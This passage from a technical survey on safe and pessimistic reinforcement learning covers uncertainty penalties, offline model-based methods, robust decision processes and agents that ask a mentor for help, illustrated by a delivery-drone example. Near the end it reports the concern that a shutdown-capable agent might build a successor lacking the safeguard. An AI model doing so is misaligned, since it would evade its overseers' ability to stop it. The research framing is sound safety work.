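They ran the same trained model with and without the penalty to see how caution affected behaviour. The ordinary planner clipped the corner. The cautious planner drove more slowly and took a wider turn, and sometimes swung out very wide, reversed and completed the turn. Like Kahn's robots, it slowed down without an explicit instruction to do so.

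More caution did not always reduce accidents. When the researchers lowered β to 0.25, which made the networks give warnings more readily, the car often did not turn at all. This kept it away from a known danger, but it occasionally hit other road edges that it had not encountered during training.

### Avoiding noise while seeking the unknown

Another drawback of slowing down in unfamiliar places is that an agent that avoids them never learns whether they were safe. *Mind the Uncertainty* (Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues, 2023), first published in 2022 as *Risk-Averse Zero-Order Trajectory Optimization*, presents RAZER, a planner that penalises aleatoric uncertainty but gives a bonus for epistemic uncertainty. It would send the delivery drone to explore the park and keep it away from the windy gap.

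The cost of a plan is the sum of four terms over its steps:

expected task cost + w₁ × noise − w₂ × disagreement + w₃ × (steps at which the risk exceeds δ)

Noise is the standard deviation the networks predict, averaged over simulated outcomes, and disagreement is the spread of their predictions when they all start from the same average state. The last term is an explicit constraint. The engineer defines a forbidden region, and the planner adds a very large penalty for each step at which the predicted probability of entering it exceeds δ.

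The clearest test was a maze with three bridges over lava. The shortest bridge has random gusts of wind, another is slightly longer and has no walls, and the longest has walls. An agent without the bonus found one way across and stopped exploring, while agents with a larger bonus covered more of the maze. The researchers then compared planners over 50 runs, using a model trained with the bonus. PETS, which plans using only the average outcome, sometimes tried the windy bridge and reached the goal in 58% of runs. RAZER's success rate rose as they increased the penalty on noise, reaching 96% at best. A penalty on noise can slow an agent down just as a penalty on the unknown does, and when they increased it too far, the agent moved so slowly that its reward fell.

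In another task, a robot arm had to move a box across a table, with noise in its gripper for part of the way. With the penalty, it slid the box through the noisy area and lifted it only afterwards, dropping it in fewer than 20% of runs even under considerable noise. A four-legged robot that had to lean over a fragile object almost always stayed out of the forbidden region, but it followed its targets less accurately. In both experiments the planner used copies of the true simulator instead of a learned model, so the results are evidence about how to plan with good uncertainty estimates but don't show that a learned model can supply them. A simulated running robot did learn its model from scratch, and it broke a height limit much less often than it did under PETS with the same penalty for violations.

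The bonus draws the agent to places where it has few data, and its only protection there is the constraint term, which uses risk estimates from the same poorly trained model. Falling into simulated lava does no damage, so the maze doesn't test how serious this problem is. The agent in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) also explores optimistically, but it falls back on a conservative policy supplied in advance when necessary. The paper proves that this keeps the agent safe throughout learning.

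### Pessimism in the policy update

All these planners need a model, but many reinforcement learning algorithms work without one. They adjust the parameters of a policy network directly, using recent experience to estimate which small changes will improve it. *SHAPO* (Sharpness-Aware Policy Optimization), by Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), makes these changes more cautiously.

Let θ be the policy's parameters and U(θ) the estimated improvement over the current policy, counting both reward and cost. The matrix F, called the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly a change in the parameters changes the probabilities of the policy's actions. Each update has four steps:

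1. Compute g, the gradient of U at θ. This is the direction in which the policy seems to improve fastest.
2. Move the opposite way, to a nearby policy that seems worse: θ′ = θ − √(2δ₁ / gᵀF⁻¹g) F⁻¹g.
3. Compute a new gradient g′ at θ′.
4. Return to θ and use the new gradient to update it: θ ← θ + √(2δ₂ / g′ᵀF⁻¹g′) F⁻¹g′.

δ₁ and δ₂ limit how much the action probabilities can shift in the downward and upward moves. TRPO, an ordinary algorithm of this type, would use g in the last step and skip the two middle steps.

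Mani and colleagues illustrate their formula with δ₁ = 0.005. At that value, if a single action drawn from a normal distribution lies three standard deviations from the policy's average, the formula makes its influence on the policy 30% stronger than usual when the action turns out badly and 24% weaker when it turns out well. The policy therefore learns more from rare failures than from rare successes. In most of the experiments, the best δ₁ was about 0.0001, which changes this influence by only about 4% in either direction. This simplified case may understate what happens in a full network, but it suggests that the correction is mild.

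Mani and colleagues interpret the downward move as pessimism about epistemic uncertainty. If the policy's parameters are estimated from n independent samples, and the uncertainty about them is normal with covariance F⁻¹/n, then θ′ is the most likely set of parameters whose estimated performance is as bad as some low percentile. The equation δ₁ = z²/(2n) determines the percentile, where z is the matching point on the standard normal curve. For the 5th percentile, z is −1.645, so δ₁ = 0.0001 corresponds to about 13,500 independent samples.

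In practice n is unknown, because successive moments in a simulation are strongly correlated. Mani and colleagues therefore keep δ₁ fixed, so the implied pessimism grows as data accumulate. If all 10 million steps of a training run counted as independent, θ′ would end up 45 standard deviations below the mean, so the percentile can't be taken literally. Kahn's robots did the opposite, starting cautiously and then speeding up. The researchers defend growing pessimism by arguing that too much pessimism early on would suppress exploration. They also tried a fixed percentile, for which δ₁ shrinks as data accumulate, and this too did better than the unmodified algorithm.

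The experiments added SHAPO to four existing algorithms that already limit cost (CPO, CRPO, PIDLag and SauteRL). Two of the tasks came from Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation problems. The agent had to reach a goal or press buttons in the right order while avoiding hazards, with a cost limit of 10 and 10 million training steps. In the other two tasks, a four-legged and a two-legged robot had to run without falling, with 5 million training steps. SauteRL could not be used on the running tasks because it tracks the remaining cost budget, which is zero there. Each result is an average over five seeds.

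SHAPO improved safety, return or both in every task. For example, SauteRL already had the lowest cost rate in the goal task, and SHAPO reduced it further without lowering the return. On the four-legged robot, SHAPO also reduced the 95th percentile of cost per episode, an improvement in the worst episodes that an average can hide. Training on the goal task took 100 minutes with SHAPO instead of 85. The researchers tuned only the settings that SHAPO adds to each algorithm.

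Two other comparisons help explain the gains. Measuring the downward move by plain distance between parameters, without F, worked less well. Applying a similar perturbation only to the network that estimates future reward and cost did not make exploration safer and could increase cost, because that network's training penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally.

In these tests the underlying algorithm still supplied the cost limit, and SHAPO adds no guarantee that the agent will stay within it during training. Mani and colleagues also tested SHAPO with no cost signal, on top of PPO, a standard algorithm that only maximises reward. The two robots that could fall did so less often and learned faster, since a fall ends the episode and prevents further reward. A third robot, whose episodes continue however it moves, gained little.

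## Training from fixed data with a charge for uncertainty

Kahn's robots could correct a wrong prediction by acting on it, at the risk of a slow crash. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed set of transitions already collected by another policy, called the behaviour policy. It cannot crash during training, but it also cannot correct its predictions by acting on them, so any mistake left in its model is still there when it is deployed.

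Suppose a delivery company has recorded thousands of flights through the gap and around the detour, but only a few over the park, all on calm days. A model trained on these recordings predicts that the park route takes six moves and returns 100 − 12 = 88. On an ordinary day, the wind pushes the drone back so often that the trip takes 18 moves on average and returns 64. A planner that maximizes predicted return picks the park because 88 is the highest prediction. The more policies it compares, the more likely it is to pick one because of a similar prediction error.

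Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, ran such a planner on recordings of four simulated robots. At first it did about as well as earlier offline methods, but on three of the robots its real performance could fall quickly after a few hundred updates, which suggests that the policy was exploiting the model's errors.

### Subtracting a penalty from the reward

The method in *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) keeps the planner and changes the reward to

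r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

where u estimates the model's error for that state and action, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Training goes as follows:

1. Train an ensemble on the recordings to predict the next state and the reward.
2. Start from a recorded state and simulate a few steps under the current policy.
3. Subtract λu from each predicted reward.
4. Update the policy on the simulated and recorded transitions, and return to step 2.

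If the penalties for the park route add up to 30, its return in the model falls from 88 to 58, and the planner chooses a route covered by more data.

Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on 12 datasets from D4RL, a benchmark of recordings, mostly of simulated robots. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. MOPO averaged 36.7, while MBPO, the algorithm it builds on, which has no penalty for uncertainty, averaged 23.5. MOPO did better than MBPO on 11 of the 12 datasets. On the other one, MOPO scored 23.7, MBPO scored 56.0, and a policy that imitated the recorded actions scored 111.9.

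An agent trained with the penalty can still learn behavior that isn't in the recordings. In one test, the recordings were of a robot running, and the new task was to jump as high as possible while running. MOPO's return was about 4,017, compared with 2,971 for MBPO and 1,809 for the best recording.

### Why the penalised return is a lower bound

Let V(s) be the return that the policy would really collect from state s onwards. To compare a simulated run with a real one, imagine a run in which the model generates the first j steps and the real environment generates the rest. Raising j by one changes the source of a single transition. The resulting change in return depends on

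G(s, a) = (average V(s′) under the model) − (average V(s′) in reality)

Adding up these changes over all steps gives

model return − true return = γ × (expected discounted sum of G over the simulated run)

G is unknown because V is unknown, so Yu and colleagues replace it with something larger:

1. The size of G is at most c × d, where d is the distance between the predicted and real distributions of the next state, and c is the largest size V can have. If every reward lies between −R and R, then c = R/(1−γ).
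2. Assume that d(s, a) ≤ u(s, a) for every state and action.
3. Set λ = γc. The penalty on each step is then at least as large as the amount by which that step can inflate the return.

It follows that

true return ≥ expected discounted sum of (r − λu) in the model

The penalty in this proof has to be severe because a wrong next state can affect everything that happens afterwards. Here d is the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the true ones. Suppose the model gives a gust a 5% chance and the true chance is 5.5%. Then d is 0.01, half of it from the gust and half from its absence. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, c is 100 and λ is 99, so even if u equals d exactly, the penalty is 0.99, which cancels almost all of the best possible reward for the step.

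Yu and colleagues also prove that the policy with the highest penalised return does nearly as well as any policy the model predicts accurately. Its true return is at least that of any other policy minus twice the other policy's total penalty. If the detour's true return is 76 and its penalties add up to 3, the chosen policy's true return is at least 70. The behaviour policy should have a small penalty because the data come from it, so the chosen policy should do about as well or better.

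### Ending the run where the model is poor

MOReL separates known from unknown state-action pairs with a hard boundary, whereas MOPO applies a gradual penalty. A pair is known if the predicted distribution of next states is guaranteed to be within a distance α of the real one. Any unknown action sends the simulated agent to HALT, an extra state it can't leave, where it receives a reward of −κ at every step. If κ equals the largest possible reward R, the return from HALT is −R/(1−γ), the lowest possible. Yu and colleagues point out that a gradual penalty has an advantage, because it lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states.

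Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy's return in the altered model can exceed its true return by at most 2γRα/(1−γ)², plus a term for errors in the predicted starting state. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, an α of 0.001 allows an excess of 19.8. An α of 0.01 allows 198, which makes the bound useless because every return lies between −100 and 100. The guarantee is therefore useful only when the model is very accurate. In their experiments, however, the return in the altered model never substantially exceeded the true return.

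Neither method can compensate for data that were never collected. On Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, MOReL reached a return of 3,642 when trained on recordings of a half-trained policy but only 2,354 when trained on recordings of random behaviour.

A more recent method, in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also ends the simulated run at poorly known actions, but sets the reward to zero from then on instead of giving a large penalty. In general, zero is pessimistic only if the agent could otherwise expect a positive total. A drone that loses 2 points per move and is more than 50 moves from its delivery would score higher by ending the flight at zero.

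### Disagreement is not an error bound

Both proofs need a quantity that bounds the model's real error, but neither implementation has one. MOPO's u is the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble outputs, which mostly reflects noise. MOReL takes the largest difference between the predictions of any two of its four networks and compares it with a threshold that the engineer chooses.

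These numbers are computed from the networks alone, but the real error also depends on the environment. If all four networks make the same prediction of calm air over the park, their disagreement is zero even in strong wind, so raising λ adds no penalty. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees" and leave λ for the user to choose. The theorem's lower bound applies to an ideal version of the algorithm that nobody has run on these robots.

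How far the practical estimates fall short is an empirical matter. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies without a penalty and kept those whose returns the model overestimated most. They replayed the simulated actions in the true simulator and compared each uncertainty estimate with the actual error. A rank correlation of 1 would be a perfect ordering:

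| Estimate | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Largest disagreement (MOReL) | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation of the whole ensemble | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Divergence of one network from the rest | −0.02 | 0.22 |

The better estimates are informative about error, but a correlation of 0.6 does not bound it. Lu and colleagues also found that the estimates are more useful for detecting prediction errors than for detecting distance from the data, and can be small for states far from any recorded ones. This is harmless if the model is accurate in those states, but it means that a small penalty is not evidence that the agent has stayed near its data.

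The choice of settings strongly affects performance. Lu and colleagues raised MOPO's average score from 34.2 to 65.2 by tuning the type of uncertainty estimate, λ, the number of networks and the length of the simulated runs separately for each dataset. One of the best settings for Hopper used a λ of about 37, whereas MOPO's developers had tried only 1 and 5.

The penalty may mainly correct a problem other than model error. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that all the methods of this type failed completely on most of the environments when the true dynamics replaced the learned model. The reasoning behind MOPO and MOReL implies that the agent should then do better than ever, because there is no model error left to penalise. The paper attributes the failure to states that the short simulated runs can only just reach, where the agent relies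 on value estimates that training never corrects. If that is right, a penalty can improve results for reasons that have little to do with the proof.

### A bound on return is not a bound on harm

Suppose u really did bound the model's error, and the reward for the drone still left out crashes. With penalties of 1 for the gap and 3 for the detour, the three routes compare as follows:

| Route | Return in model | Penalty | Penalised return | True return | True crash rate |
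|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 82.5 | 1 | 81.5 | 82.5 | 9.75% |
| Detour | 76 | 3 | 73 | 76 | 0% |
| Park | 88 | 30 | 58 | 64 | 0% |

Every penalised return is below the true return, as the theorem requires. Without the penalty, the planner sends the drone over the park, where it wastes time but hits nothing. The penalty makes the planner choose the gap instead, where the drone crashes on nearly one delivery in ten. This raises the true return from 64 to 82.5 but makes the drone more dangerous, because the data covers the gap well and crashes don't affect the reward.

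Subtracting 100 points per crash, as before, lowers the gap's penalised return to 71.8, so the detour scores higher. A lower bound on return limits harm only to the extent that harm lowers the return. The other way to get safety from pessimism is to make sure the data contain no harmful behaviour, so that an agent that stays within the data has none to choose.

### The survival instinct

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that pessimistic agents can behave well even when the reward is wrong. They replaced every recorded reward in standard datasets with zero, a random number or its own negative. Many of the resulting agents outperformed the behaviour policy, and a few outperformed agents trained on the true reward.

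Their explanation is that a pessimistic agent assigns a very low value to anything outside its data, which gives it a reason to stay inside whatever the reward is. Suppose the penalty for leaving the data is 200 and γ is 0.99. If every reward is zero, a policy that leaves after 20 steps has a value of −200 × 0.99²⁰, or about −164, while one that never leaves has a value of 0. If the reward is −0.5 at every step, staying forever has a value of −50 and leaving after 20 steps about −173. The agent stays in both cases. But if the penalty is only 20, the two values in the second case are −50 and about −25, so the agent leaves. To keep the agent inside its data whatever the reward is, the penalty has to be large compared with the rewards.

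Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent approximately solves an implicit constrained problem, which is to maximise whatever reward it is given while staying in the region covered by the data. The proof covers MOPO and MOReL, but the experiments used only algorithms that do not learn a model of the environment.

Staying within the data leads to good behaviour only if the data are biased in the right direction. Such bias often arises because bad runs end early. The recording stops when Hopper falls, so the long recordings are the ones in which it stayed upright. In the dataset from a half-trained policy, Hopper stayed up for an average of 457 steps out of a possible 1,000. Agents trained on it with the ATAC algorithm averaged more than 997 steps under each of the three wrong rewards, against 808 under the true reward. Part of this gap arose because the researchers had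 deleted the recorded falls from the datasets with wrong rewards. When they were also deleted from the dataset with the true reward, its average rose to 840 steps. Other algorithms were less reliable. CQL, for example, kept Hopper up for only 447 steps when the rewards were random.

Episodes in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, never end early, so its long recordings are no better than its short ones. On most of its datasets, agents trained with wrong rewards at best matched the recorded behaviour. More varied data also weakened the effect. If the recordings contain many ways to survive, some of them bad, the agent needs a correct reward to choose among them.

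### What the data must contain

If the data cover only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within those states, a sufficiently pessimistic agent visits only safe states with high probability. The behaviour policy doesn't need to have been safe, since engineers who know which states are unsafe can delete them from the data afterwards.

Deleting a crash from the data can also help an agent avoid the irrecoverable states that precede it. All recorded paths through those states then lead to a region without data, so an agent that plans far enough ahead stays away from them. This does not protect an agent that only imitates recorded actions one at a time.

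Li and colleagues tested this on offline Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated navigation tasks with a cost for unsafe behaviour. They deleted every transition with a cost and trained two pessimistic algorithms, ATAC and PSPI, on what was left. For comparison they used the best result on each task from algorithms designed for offline safety, which train on all the data and know the cost limit. The table gives the costs for the simpler of the two robots, with the limit scaled to 1:

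| Task | ATAC | PSPI | Best specialised algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button 1 | 0.82 | 1.04 | 1.35 |
| Button 2 | 0.89 | 1.29 | 1.51 |
| Circle 1 | 2.79 | 2.39 | 0.69 |
| Circle 2 | 4.45 | 2.84 | 1.05 |
| Goal 1 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Goal 2 | 2.30 | 2.55 | 1.31 |
| Push 1 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Push 2 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.99 |

ATAC kept within the limit on five of the eight tasks and the specialised algorithms on four, which is a good result for a method with no explicit constraint. But the specialised algorithms earned more reward on seven tasks, and ATAC's worst violations were much larger than theirs. None of the agents came close to the theorem's ideal. The training data contained no cost, yet even the lowest figure in the table, 0.51, corresponds to a cost of about 17 per episode. Li and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

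The same instinct doesn't protect against unsafe behaviour that remains in the data. Li and colleagues explain that they deleted falls from the Hopper data because an agent could otherwise stay within the data by falling over, and only the reward would discourage it from doing so. They also warn that data can be biased against what the user wants, so that even the correct reward may not produce the right behaviour. Their examples are gender and racial biases in recorded decisions, which relabelling the rewards doesn't easily remove.

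For the drone, the company would have to delete the recorded crashes in the gap. That would leave only the nine in ten flights that got through, so the gap would look like a safe four-move route, and a model trained on those flights would predict no crashes. The theorem assumes that the data reflect the environment's real transitions, and deleting only the unlucky outcomes of an action breaks that assumption. To keep the drone out of the gap, the company would also have to delete the successful flights through it.

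### Later tests

In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) re-evaluated ten offline algorithms on nine datasets. Three of the algorithms, MOPO, MOReL and COMBO, learn a model. COMBO lowers its value estimates directly instead of measuring uncertainty. Only three of the datasets involved simulated locomotion, the type of task for which these model-based methods became known. On the other six, which included robot-hand, kitchen and maze tasks, none of the three methods ranked higher than sixth or did better than simple imitation.

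Part of the weakness may come from how these methods train the policy. Jackson and colleagues kept MOPO's model but replaced the algorithm that learns from it. The combination beat the other model-based methods on six of the nine datasets and tied with MOPO on the rest.

They also criticise the many researchers who choose settings such as λ by training policies with various values, running them in the environment itself and reporting the best. For a simulated robot this makes the comparison unfair, but on a real one each run is a trial of an untested policy, which is the risk that offline learning was supposed to avoid. Earlier model-based methods also took the rule for when an episode ends directly from the simulator, which for a robot like Hopper means telling the agent what counts as a fall.

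Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, applied MOPO's penalty to ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Their system is an early version of RWM-U, whose uncertainty estimates Singh later examined. Here u is the variance of the ensemble's predictions. The recordings came from an expert policy that already walked well. With λ at 0.5 or less, the policy earned high rewards in the model but failed badly under the true dynamics, where the robot often hit things or couldn't walk. With λ at 2 or more, the policy stayed so close to familiar movements that it learned little. A value in between worked, although Singh's measurements imply that no single λ suits both short and long predictions. The researchers also ran a policy on the physical robot, and they believe it was the first walking policy learned with a model entirely from recorded data and deployed on hardware.

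## Planning for the worst plausible world and asking for help

MOPO and MOReL each plan in a single altered model, where actions with poorly known effects receive less reward or end the run. A planner can instead keep several models that fit the data and judge each policy by the model in which it performs worst. The designers then have to decide which models count as plausible, and that decision largely determines how safe and how overcautious the agent is.

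### Robust decision processes

In 2005 Iyengar, and also Nilim and El Ghaoui, worked this idea out for Markov decision processes. In a robust Markov decision process, the agent knows only that the transition probabilities P lie in some set, called the uncertainty set. It looks for the policy π that achieves

max over π of [ min over P in the set of R(π, P) ]

where R(π, P) is the expected return of π under P. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describes this as a game against an adversary who picks the worst P for whatever policy the agent chooses.

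Suppose the delivery company has recorded too few flights through the gap to be sure that the crash risk is 5% per move, and any risk from 2% to 10% fits its records. At 10%, the gap route returns about 73.6 on average, less than the detour's 76, so the robust planner takes the detour even though the reward contains no penalty for crashes. If more flights narrowed the range to between 4% and 6%, the worst-case average return would be 80.7 and the planner would fly through the gap.

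Computing such a policy is practical only for some uncertainty sets. The 2005 papers rely on a condition called sa-rectangularity, under which the adversary chooses the probabilities for each state and action independently of all the others. As Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explain, this lets the planner use dynamic programming, which builds the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it:

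v(s) = max over a of [ min over P(· | s, a) of Σ P(s′ | s, a) (r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)) ]

Assuming independence can add worlds to the set that nobody considers plausible. Suppose the wind blows all day from either the east or the west. One direction gives a crash risk of 2% on the first move through the gap and 8% on the second, and the other direction reverses these risks. Either way, the drone crashes on 9.8% of flights. A rectangular set also includes a world with an 8% risk on both moves, where the drone crashes on 15.4% of flights. Dynamic programming still works if the adversary's choices are independent only between states, a weaker condition called s-rectangularity.

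For general uncertainty sets, Grand-Clément shows that checking whether a fixed policy's worst-case return falls below a given number can be NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to exist. The best policy may also need memory. In one example, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One always leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, but the agent doesn't know which is which. The best policy that ignores the past tosses a coin every time, which guarantees a return of 24.9 with γ = 0.99. A policy that tosses a coin once and remembers the result guarantees 49.3.

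### Bad luck and wrong models

A worst case over models is different from a worst case over outcomes. A common measure of bad outcomes is conditional value at risk, the average of the worst fraction α of all outcomes. At α = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks it approaches the worst outcome. CARL's reward-only planner used this measure with α = 0.5, averaging the worse half of its simulated outcomes.

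The same formula can also rank rival models. The planner computes each policy's expected return under every model, then averages the worst fraction α of those figures, weighting each model by its probability. Suppose the agent holds ten equally likely models of the park. Nine predict a six-move trip, which returns 88, and one predicts that headwinds stretch it to thirty moves, which returns 40. All ten agree about the gap and the detour. With α = 0.2, the routes compare as follows:

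| Route | Ordinary average | Worst 20% of flights | Worst 20% of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 82.5 | 44.7 | 82.5 |
| Detour | 76 | 76 | 76 |
| Park | 83.2 | 64 | 64 |

The ordinary planner flies over the park, a planner averse to bad flights takes the detour, and a planner averse to bad models goes through the gap. More data would change the park's figures but not the gap's 44.7, because that figure comes from aleatoric uncertainty.

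For a fixed distribution of outcomes, the average of the worst 20% equals the worst average an adversary could produce by making outcomes up to five times as likely. For the gap, the adversary would raise the crash rate from 9.75% to 48.75% of flights. Conditional value at risk over flights is therefore also a worst case over a set of worlds, but this set does not shrink as the agent learns. When applied to models instead, with α close to zero, it becomes the robust criterion over those models. That version guards against uncertainty about which model is right, but leaves only the reward to discourage risks that are already well understood.

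### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, object that the robust methods assume the agent already knows every transition probability approximately, including those around failures. To learn these probabilities, the agent would have to observe the failures that its policy is supposed to avoid.

Their own agent begins with a belief over a countable set of world-models. A world-model takes the whole history of actions, observations and rewards and gives probabilities for what comes next. It need not be a Markov decision process, so the agent can consider worlds that never return to the same state. The agent also has a mentor, either a human or a trusted policy, and keeps a separate belief about how the mentor behaves. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies discounted totals by 1 − γ so that values do too. At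 every step it does the following:

1. Update the probability of each world-model by Bayes' rule.
2. Take the most probable models in order until their combined probability exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose.
3. Find the policy whose lowest value among those models is highest. Call that value Y, the pessimistic value.
4. Draw one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to the current beliefs, and compute the value X of that mentor in that world.
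5. Draw a random positive margin Z. If X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0, let the mentor choose the action. Otherwise follow the policy from step 3.

Suppose the drone's beliefs about the air over the park are these, with a remaining 2% spread over other models:

| World-model | Probability | Value of park route | Value of detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm air | 60% | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Steady breeze | 30% | 0.80 | 0.76 |
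| Strong downdraughts | 8% | 0.10 | 0.70 |

With β = 0.85, the agent considers only calm air and a steady breeze. The park's worst value is 0.80, so the agent flies over the park. With β = 0.95, it must also consider downdraughts. The park's worst value then drops to 0.10, so the agent takes the detour, with Y = 0.70.

Without help, this agent would keep taking the detour and never learn about the park. Suppose it draws the calm-air model and a mentor who would fly over the park, so X = 0.88. If Z is uniform between 0 and 2, one of the distributions Cohen and Hutter suggest, the agent hands control to the mentor with probability 0.18/2, or 9%. The mentor may then fly over the park. If the air is calm, the downdraught model loses probability, and eventually the agent ignores it and takes the route without help. Z must sometimes be very small, because otherwise the agent would never ask for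 help when the mentor seems only slightly better.

### What the theorems promise, and on what conditions

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the long-run value of the agent's policy at least approaches the mentor's. It can be higher. In a toy example, the mentor picks heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, where heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0.5. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, whatever β is. They also prove that the probability of asking the mentor goes to zero.

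The safety theorem does not require a list of dangers. Let E be any kind of event that a program could recognise from the history and the latest action, such as sending the drone into restricted airspace. The agent's models include the true world μ and a world μ_E that matches μ exactly until E happens, then gives zero reward forever. Until E happens, both models predict every observation equally well, so no evidence can lower the probability of μ_E relative to μ. If β is high enough to keep μ_E among the plausible models, any policy whose next action causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent prefers any action with a positive worst-case value, and if there is none, it hands control to the mentor. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) similarly argues that even an ideal predictor has to stay uncertain about its environment, so greater intelligence would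 not remove this uncertainty.

The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time is at most

δ = (1 − β) / w(μ_E)

where w(μ_E) is the agent's initial belief in μ_E. The bound holds because evidence rarely misleads a Bayesian badly: the chance that belief in the true world ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c. If w(μ_E) is one in a million and the designers want δ to be 1%, they need 1 − β to be 10⁻⁸. The agent then has to plan for every world-model except those that together hold a hundred-millionth of its belief. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, which would raise the agent's belief in the true world, and in μ_E with it.

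A single value of β protects against every event whose μ_E has a high enough prior probability. The designers do not have to name these events, but they do have to judge how hard the events are to recognise, because the chosen β does not protect against events that are too complicated.

The proofs depend on several assumptions:

- The true world is among the agent's world-models, and the true mentor is among its models of the mentor.
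- The world-models include every one that a computer can run within certain limits of time and memory. This guarantees that μ_E is among them for any event that is easy enough to recognise.
- Real rewards always stay above some positive floor, although the agent believes that zero is possible. The zero reward in μ_E is then worse than anything the agent will ever observe. The floor also ensures that Y = 0 occurs only finitely often, so the agent does not go on asking for that reason forever.

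The theorem does not cover events that the mentor causes, and it covers only the first occurrence of any other event. If a human pilot crashes in the gap and the rewards afterwards are still positive, the agent can rule out the world in which a crash ends all reward. From then on, it weighs crashes against deliveries as any other planner would. A mentor who never does a harmful thing therefore protects against it much better than one who does it rarely.

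The agent is also intractable to compute in general. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates its policy to within a tolerance ε by examining every possible history up to a horizon of log ε / log γ steps. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps, and the drone's four moves alone allow more than 10²⁷⁶ sequences of that length. Cohen and Hutter hope that practical approximations of Bayesian reasoning will make the method usable in real systems, but the theorem may not hold for those approximations.

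A related design, in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), hands control to a mentor as soon as a simple catastrophic event first occurs, and the mentor can then shut the agent down. This design isn't computable either. The paper also notes that the agent might build a successor without the same safeguard, which the mentor may be unable to stop.

### Bounds on harm and on questions

Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how long the agent takes to match its mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, obtain explicit rates by requiring the agent only to avoid catastrophe, not to earn reward as well. At each of T steps, their agent sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor what to do. An action's payoff is the probability that it avoids catastrophe at that step, so the product of all the payoffs is the probability of surviving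 all T steps. The agent never sees the payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers. Its regret is the mentor's probability of survival minus its own.

For an answer to be useful later, it has to carry over to similar inputs. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalisation. If x and x′ are two inputs, m is the mentor's policy and μ is the payoff, they assume that

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

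for some constant L. Copying what the mentor did in a nearby situation is then nearly as safe as doing what the mentor would do now.

This assumption is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the agent asks for help on a vanishing share of steps, its regret approaches 1 in the worst case, meaning the mentor is certain to survive and the agent is almost certain not to. Their proof divides the inputs into many small sections, each with one safe action and one slightly risky action, so the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another.

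Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions, with inputs between 0 and 1 and L = 1. The agent asks no questions in at least 9,000 sections and guesses wrong in about half of them. It makes about 450,000 wrong choices, each with an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of making them all without a catastrophe is about 0.001%.

The solution is to assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. Formally, the class must have finite VC dimension or finite Littlestone dimension, depending on how the inputs arise. Both measure how many different patterns of answers a class can produce. The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers it when the candidate disagrees with the mentor. At each step it picks a candidate, usually at random according to the weights, and finds the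 nearest earlier input where the mentor took the action this candidate recommends. If that input is too far from the current one, the agent asks for help. It also occasionally asks at random to keep the weights accurate.

The weights keep mistakes rare, and the distance check makes each one cheap. If n numbers describe an input, regret shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the share of steps with a question in proportion to T^(−1/(4n+2)), apart from constants and logarithms. For a million steps these factors are:

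| Numbers describing an input | Regret factor | Question factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.72 |

If ten numbers describe the agent's input, halving the regret factor takes about two million times as many steps. A camera image has thousands of pixels, so the bound is useful only if a few numbers capture what matters in the image. The agent doesn't need to know L, but its safety still depends on the mentor being safe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no available mentor is nearly always safe.

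An agent that only has to avoid catastrophe could leave the drone on the ground. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to reward. In its "Heaven or Hell" problem, one untried action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell in advance which is which. Without help, no algorithm can guarantee a good result. With a mentor and the same kind of assumptions, the agent's average shortfall in reward per step and its rate of questions both go to zero, even though there are infinitely many possible states, some mistakes are permanent and nobody resets the agent.

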